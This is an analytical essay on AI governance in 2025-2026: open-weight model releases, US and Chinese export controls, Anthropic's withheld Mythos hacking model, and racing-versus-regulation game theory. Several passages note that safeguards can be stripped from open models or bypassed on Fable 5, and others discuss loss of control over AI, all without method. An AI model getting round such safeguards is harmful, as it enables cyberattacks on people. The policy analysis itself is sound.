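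Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. The scores in Amazon's (2026) announcement show whom it wanted to beat:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE, a public coding test | Amazon's private software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open, US | 74.2% | 65.4% |
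| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, China | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open, China | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, US | 71.3% | 85.3% |

Amazon says it kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but it also wrote them, so the public test is the safer comparison.

### Why a company in a race gives its model away

Publishing your work seems an odd way to win a race. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, work out when it makes sense. Each developer in their model cares only about the distance between itself and its best rival. If it publishes, it gains something, because outsiders fix bugs, build extensions and apply for jobs. Each rival gains something too, by studying and reusing the model. Publishing pays when

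own gain > best rival's position after publication − best rival's position before it.

Suppose three developers have capability scores of 100, 90 and 60, each compares itself with its strongest rival, and publishing a model is worth 5 points to the developer that does it. If the third developer publishes, the leader has little to learn and gains 2 points, while the second gains 8. The third developer's strongest rival moves only from 100 to 102, which is less than the 5 points from publishing, so the third developer is better off publishing. If the leader publishes, the second developer gains 8 points and moves from 90 to 98. That is more than the 5 points the leader would get from publishing, so the leader keeps its model closed.

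The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the record quite well. Meta and DeepSeek were behind when they published, Amazon is behind now, and OpenAI withheld its strongest models. The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on open models, which, under the theory, raises the gain from publishing. That incentive may be unnecessary for companies that are behind and far too small to persuade a leader.

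A shortage of computing power gives a company another reason to publish its weights, which the model leaves out. Krywko explains that a developer short of chips can reach more users by letting other organisations run its AI model on theirs. If so, American chip controls may have had the unintended effect of encouraging Chinese companies to publish their weights.

Mladenovic and colleagues measure the public good as total scientific progress, so their theory leaves out harm. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) includes harm in a game about releasing AI that can find software flaws. In this game, a public release leads to a Red Queen's race, in which attackers and defenders both improve and nobody is safer. A temporary gap in capability leaves society better off, because protection depends on how far apart the two sides are and not on how capable they both become. The game has at most three flaws,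 and the models' abilities had to be estimated indirectly, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how large the effect is.

### From Kimi K3 to the House report

The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1% after Kimi K3's release in July 2026, about the same as the 3.0% it fell after R1's. Nvidia lost only 4.6%. The largest losses were at two other Chinese developers whose models K3 had overtaken, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Taboga cautions that chip shares were already falling and that fighting with Iran had resumed.

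K3's success restarted efforts by parts of the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to an Axios report relayed by Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A ban would have hurt the American companies that use these models because they are cheap. In September Congress advanced a milder bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

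On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models with equipment from the telecoms company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argued that a model would be harder to remove because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

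The chairmen also make a safety argument. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months before. The chairmen say anyone could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but US government testers also rated the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

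The chairmen's recommendations don't address that danger. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the twelve recommendations include building American open-weight models, recording where companies' models come from, and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of these would have stopped the attacker in South Korea, who only had to download a model, and a criminal could strip the safeguards from an American open model too. The recommendations make more sense as responses to the chairmen's other worries, such as dependence on Beijing and hidden faults that ordinary tests would miss.

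### China guards its own models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website or app (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or central government (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

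The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and gave the example of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. AsiaOne reports that Mythos had raised this concern in Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions of it. Rivalry is the other motive. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models.

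The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The reasons are partly practical, since governments can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The US could put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them. The reasons are also partly strategic. In July, President Xi Jinping had reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI despite speculation that safety concerns would end it, and Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thinks Beijing wants other countries to adopt Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce.

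### Rules about a hazard and rules about a rival

The main official measures since R1 are easy to sort into safety rules, which limit what any developer may do because the technology could hurt people, and rules aimed at a rival, which depend on the country the developer or customer comes from.

| Measure | Main reason | Who has to act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order, January 2025 | Privacy | DeepSeek, as a chatbot provider | Yes |
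| South Korean pause, February 2025 | Privacy | DeepSeek, as an app provider | No, DeepSeek agreed to it |
| Device bans, from January 2025 | Distrust of a Chinese service | Government staff | Yes |
| US licences for the H20, April 2025 | Rivalry with China | Nvidia | Yes, relaxed from July 2025 |
| Chinese draft controls, October 2026 | Misuse and rivalry with the US | Chinese exporters | Only a duty to register some transfers |
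| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Rivalry with China | Data centres and chip exporters | Yes |
| House recommendations, November 2026 | Dependence on China, and security | Federal contractors and others | No |

Four of the seven measures target China and two protect personal data. Only the Chinese draft is partly a safety measure, and it exempts whatever is already public. None of the seven requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights.

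The sorting is rough, because a government may call a trade measure a safety measure or the reverse, and chip controls date from 2022, before any of these releases. Still, the change since 2023 is clear. LLaMA came from an American company, so senators who worried about it could only ask about misuse. R1 and K3 came from China, so a government that already had export controls and lists of banned suppliers could use them at once, though it had no comparable tool for dealing with the hazard itself.

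The EU does have one, since the AI Act's testing duties for models that pose systemic risk cover open models too.

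## Claude Mythos: a model announced and held back

Anthropic kept control over who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. It could announce the model's capabilities while giving access only to selected organisations, and the US government could later order it to block users from the model's successors. Within three months of the announcement on 7 April 2026, the government had set up a voluntary system for testing such models and had imposed, then lifted, a binding ban on foreign access to two of them. The announcement did much to bring about the voluntary system, but the ban followed a private warning about a later model.

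### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic traced the model's hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Other companies were improving the same skill, and Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times without detecting the flaw.

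Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a scheme to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Eleven large organisations joined at the start, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than forty others that maintain critical software. It offered them free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

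Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, were among the first eleven given access. They could test Mythos Preview themselves, while other rivals had only the published scores and examples.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But this was more a delay than a cancellation, because it wanted to sell models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards on a weaker model first. Alongside its warning, Anthropic argued in the same post that the US and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

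### How large the jump was

Sam Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" had a precedent. In October 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that would suit it. Anthropic did stand to gain from publicity in April, since it filed for a stock market listing within about two months. But a company can profit from a true warning, and Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*).

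The most careful outside assessment is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026. It separates two steps an attacker needs to complete, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which turns a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, scoring roughly what the trend predicted for November, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several tests were too close to solved to distinguish strong models.

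The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

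Users' reports also differed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. In curl, widely used networking code that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at this work mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

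*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, supports the view that the jump was real, though the field was already moving fast. The institute found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one that no other model ever had, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Altman's charge therefore fits the claim about finding flaws better than the claim about exploiting them. The claim about exploiting flaws matters more for the decision to hold the model back. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had such a model, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

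### Washington's first month

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms to discuss what the model could do to them (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank). AlphaGo and ChatGPT had not threatened such a specific group. Mythos had no victims either, but banks could expect to be attacked, and they have much better access to the Treasury than Elliston Berry's mother had to Senator Cruz.

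The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By early May, Axios reported, officials were looking for ways round the resulting ban so that federal agencies could use Mythos. The administration had also limited who else could have the model by blocking an expansion of Glasswing on 30 April, according to Jones Walker.

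CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements in early May to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. It had already completed more than forty such evaluations, some on models the public has never seen, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The voluntary agreements extended an existing practice to more companies. The centre was also short of money. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it, a tenth of what Anthropic set aside in credits for Glasswing. The centre's new director, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after a few days, and unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment.

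On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went much further. He said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". He named Mythos as the first model of the kind he had in mind. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so this would have been a licensing system. Altman had suggested such a system to senators in 2023, and the Trump administration had opposed it since taking office. CSIS reports that industry and other parts of the White House resisted Hassett's idea.

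### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, when some were already flying to Washington, it called the event off (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post, had telephoned the president that morning. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

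The companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI supported it, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Trump's supporters were also divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

The disputed draft was mild. Developers could volunteer to show the government a powerful model up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favoured signing, accept that 90 days is a real drawback, because companies that take part would ship later than those that do not. They also cite doubt about whether CAISI could keep up, as developers had recently released six models within three months. Opponents feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice.

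Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The notable change, according to CSIS, was a cut in the early-access period from 90 days to 30.

The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how the system should work:

- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides this with the help of classified tests of hacking ability.
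- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Under a separate clause, nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Because the wording is "up to", a company that gave officials one day would still be taking part.

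The order's firm instructions apply to the government itself. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen federal networks' defences, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The choice of the Treasury puzzled some people in industry because other agencies have more expertise in computer security. It makes more sense given Bessent's early involvement and the worry about banks.

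CSIS doubts that the order will change what companies do, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to CAISI testing. Of the four steps from attention to a lasting rule, Mythos had produced attention and a proposal within two months, but nothing that a court could enforce against a developer.

### How much of the order came from Mythos

Many observers, including CSIS, attributed the order to Mythos. A commentator on The CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), a podcast about security law, said the model "single handedly" made the administration change its policy. The Week's *AI* is more cautious, listing Mythos first among three causes.

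However, a single anonymous source told Axios that the Pentagon's testing framework predated Mythos. The claim is more believable because both of Axios' sources described the framework as fairly far along, and four weeks is a short time for several agencies to get that far from nothing.

The two accounts may concern different plans. The Pentagon framework covered AI that federal, state and local governments buy, while the June order covers any powerful model a developer is about to release. The older plan may have contributed to the newer one, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models the order covers. But Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting itself as a partner, gives a timeline that fits a response to Mythos. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach.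 That would put the start of the work around 21 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement.

The White House's March framework favoured light rules, and before April there was no public sign of a plan to review unreleased models. So Mythos very probably explains why an order on this subject existed by June and why it dealt with hacking rather than, for example, biological weapons. It explains less about the form the order took. Officials needed something quickly and took up a weaker version of Biden's reporting requirement, much as Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions would predict.

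Politics may also have contributed. Axios describes growing hostility to AI among voters, including Trump's own, and the midterm elections were five months away. That pressure would have existed without Mythos, but it had not led to an order before.

### OpenAI's answer

On 14 April, a week after Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model trained to refuse fewer requests from people doing legitimate security work. Willison (2026) saw it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* described the next general model, GPT-5.5, in the same way.

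| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Opens Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified security workers |
| 7 April | Gives Mythos Preview to more than fifty organisations | |
| 14 April | | Announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and expands the programme |
| May | | Previews GPT-5.5-Cyber, two weeks after GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
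| 22 June | | Releases a stronger cyber model and lets security firms build its tools into their products |
| 26 June | Wins permission to restore Mythos 5 for some US users | Limits its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved |

OpenAI's own account, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), does not mention a rival. It presents the April step as preparation for stronger models due in the following few months, and cites earlier work in support. OpenAI had begun hacking-specific safety training with GPT-5.2, had rated GPT-5.4 as highly capable in this field, and had spent six months testing a tool that finds and repairs flaws.

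Anthropic chose which organisations got access, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity, and gave them more freedom as they proved more about themselves. OpenAI wrote in its post that it was not practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a reply to Glasswing. GPT-5.5 refused ordinary users' requests to write an exploit, even for a flaw that was already public, and invited them to apply for verification, according to OpenAI's introduction of the access levels. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* calls OpenAI's approach the opposite of Anthropic's.

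The contrast later narrowed somewhat. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive version, only as a limited preview, and showed it to selected companies and agencies under a programme named Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June a partner scheme, also called Daybreak, let approved security firms use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the services they sell. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models themselves. The scheme extended protection to customers who would never have passed, or applied for, verification.

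It is unclear whether OpenAI was racing. It could not have built GPT-5.5 in the few weeks after the Mythos announcement, so at most the announcement changed when OpenAI released the model or how it described it. The release of GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April is more suspicious, because if OpenAI had a cyber version nearly ready, it had an obvious reason to announce it that week. But nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI skipped a test or moved the release date. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) allows for "Anthropic envy" but also sees a safer way of releasing dangerous models emerging.

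The public evidence suggests that the companies competed for publicity and customers, but it is too thin to show harmful racing. The announcement may also have spread a precaution, if Anthropic's example persuaded OpenAI to check users before giving them access to its most permissive models. However, OpenAI's programme was already two months old by then.

Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class to the public in only nine weeks, while competing with OpenAI to list its shares. But it says it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic and outside groups, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards.

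### Fable 5 and the directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems checked requests to it and passed those about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected Glasswing partners.

The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He named Mythos as the prime example of the threat from such models.

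On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Wingrove and Metz call the directive the US government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

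Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. Their information came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Amazon's chief executive had also raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by Just Security. A private report therefore prompted the only binding action in the episode. Mythos' announcement two months earlier had made officials alert to such reports, but it cannot have been the immediate cause.

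Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that the weakness was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that no developer could yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic is an interested party, but it later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

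Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agreed that Anthropic had invited heavy controls, but still considered the directive a significant escalation in government control over computing. The timing gives some support to their complaint, since the company had spent two months telling Washington that such models were dangerous. But their complaint does not explain why OpenAI's comparable models had attracted less pressure. The feud with the Pentagon might explain the difference, and so might Anthropic's decision to offer its model to the general public.

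On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards, which block harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious weaknesses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a safeguard bypass is, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a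 two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

On the same day that Mythos 5 won its partial clearance, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request. The June order had ruled out mandatory approval of new models, yet three and a half weeks later two leading developers were waiting for officials to agree on who could use their products. The directive had shown what could happen to a company that released a model officials distrusted, so companies had more reason to comply with a request than they had in May. The Mythos announcement might have hurried OpenAI, but the government slowed the company for a time.

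The directive's speed fits the pattern from Italy and China in 2023, when regulators with existing powers acted first. But relying on existing powers also weakened the directive. Export law concerns foreigners, so the government treated a possible fault in a product as a question of nationality, although an American criminal could have exploited the same fault. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, asked whether the ban previewed how the administration would regulate AI.

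### The view from Europe

European politicians reacted most strongly to being cut off. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The directive came just before a G7 summit in France, where dependence on American technology was already a concern. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their critical systems.

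In a memorandum the week before, the White House had insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security notes that Washington then made Anthropic do nearly the same thing to US allies. The partial clearance of 26 June covered only American institutions, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

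Politicians like Retailleau concluded that Europe needs its own technology. That resembles South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo more than a demand for safety rules, and it will add competitors to the race if governments act on it. The EU also had less reason to write new rules, because the AI Act's testing duties would very likely cover a model like Mythos, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Britain responded by testing the model, which its institute could do because Anthropic allowed it.

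### What was left by December

The directive did not lead to a lasting rule. Anthropic was selling its models again, and its promises to the government were voluntary. On 6 October it made Glasswing part of a more permanent programme for verified security professionals, which it expanded into three tiers of access. Glasswing members moved to the tier called Specialized Access. All three tiers offered the most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. This is close to OpenAI's system, so the companies disagreed much less than they had in April over whether to pick organisations or check users.

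The head start for defenders was also running out, as Zhipu's open-weight model had reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks by September.

Congress had still passed no general law on AI. In June, Anthropic had asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

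A requirement to go to court would have made the directive of 12 June much harder to issue, if it had also replaced the government's power to use export controls. Anthropic had just lost two products for more than two weeks on evidence it considered trivial, so its interest in such a clause is understandable. But the clause also makes it hard for the regulator Amodei had asked for to act before a release, when the evidence of danger will often be a disputed test result.

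The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

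## How the argument from competition weakens or stops rules

In July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to block unsafe releases, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the result concerning. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he complained America was "tying itself in knots", partly because of the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

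K3 also strengthened the case for rules. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which gave anyone worried about what such models can do a new reason to want rules quickly. But Sacks could answer that an approval process in Washington would delay only American companies, because no US regulator can stop a Chinese developer from publishing. President Trump had used similar reasoning in May, when he postponed the order on testing new models.

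In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". The argument holds only if four claims are all true: a rival is close, the rule would slow domestic developers, the rival would not adopt a similar rule, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

### Is a rival close?

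After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Abiri rejects the argument from competition but cites figures that support its claim that the lead is small. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

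People were making the argument from competition well before Chinese developers closed the gap with the US. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". The newsletter replied that Chinese developers were well behind, so the US could adopt some guardrails without falling behind. That reply is weaker now because it depended on a large US lead.

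In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) answer the argument from competition by denying that AI competition is a race. It has no finish line, they argue, because rivals quickly copy whatever the leader achieves. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors could now see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If speeding up also speeds up the rival, a close rival is a reason to doubt that moving faster can produce a lasting lead.

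Some technical leads do last. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. A defender of the argument can also say that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI systems begin to improve themselves, since the first developer to reach that point might stay ahead permanently. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Much of the disagreement about racing is over this forecast, which can't be settled from the history of earlier models.

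### Would the rule slow developers at home?

Some rules clearly place a heavy burden on companies. Abiri accepts that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. In China, Baidu waited about six months for regulators to finish a security assessment of its chatbot Ernie Bot, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months.

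Abiri responds that the design of a rule matters more than its existence. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Leading Chinese AI models passed their assessments within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

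These cases show that a regulator with clear procedures can work fast, but not that a drug reaches patients sooner than it would without any review, which is the comparison a country in a hurry is making. The burden of rules also depends on who has to comply. The fear that rules will crush start-ups is a weaker objection to duties that apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models.

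### Would the rival follow?

In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "(Obviously not.)". He was wrong about China, whose binding rules on generative AI had been in force since August 2023. By March 2025 companies had registered 346 services under those rules.

His underlying worry is harder to dismiss. China's rules deal largely with what chatbots may write, whereas Biden's order asked for the results of safety tests on the most powerful models. Chinese regulators softened their 2023 draft partly because they feared falling behind, and Abiri finds a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing too. An American requirement to test models for dangerous abilities would not bind Moonshot, and China might not copy it.

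Some rules are worth having even if nobody else adopts them. A test that catches a dangerous fault in an American model protects the people who would have used that model, whatever Moonshot does. The argument from competition doesn't apply to export controls, because they slow the rival. This helps explain why the US government has found them much easier to adopt than duties on its own developers.

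### Would losing the lead be worse than the risk?

Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused AI development for safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI under Chinese control). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where AI systems do not reliably do what people want. An older argument by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski supports them. He argued that a large advantage on one side keeps the peace, because the strong side has no need to fight and the weak side would be foolish to try. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants binding safety rules, but he also warned Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.

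Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth having, but worth much less than the argument from competition assumes. Customers switch easily between AI products, so being first brings little lasting advantage. A military lead would be permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable the other side, and a country that saw a rival developing a weapon capable of this might strike first. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would endanger whoever built it if nobody could control it. Arbel and Tokson want officials to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for medicines or cars.

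*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) tests the claim with a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races alone is more likely to win. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. Loss of control is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much greater than 1.

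Suppose that the states are level and that luck matters only a little (the model's uncertainty, σ, is 0.1). With *C* = 2, so that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, each state can expect:

| Your choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by matching the other, so both will pause if each trusts the other to. When *C* is only 1, a state that races against a pausing rival gets 0.57 instead of 0.50, and both race even though they would be better off if both paused. A mutual pause holds when

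*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × (1 − *p*) − 1,

where *W* is the winner's advantage (1 here), *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85) and *p* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice (0.5). The threshold comes to 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

A public demonstration can have opposing effects in this model. An alarming feat raises *C*, but proof that the technology is achievable lowers σ, and certainty favours racing. Alarm and racing can therefore increase together, as an example with invented numbers shows. If σ starts at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.76, and a mutual pause is stable when both states set *C* at 1. Suppose a demonstration then frightens both states into raising *C* to 1.5 but also convinces them that superintelligence is within reach, so that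 σ falls to 0.1. The threshold rises to 1.6 and the pause collapses, although both states are more afraid than before.

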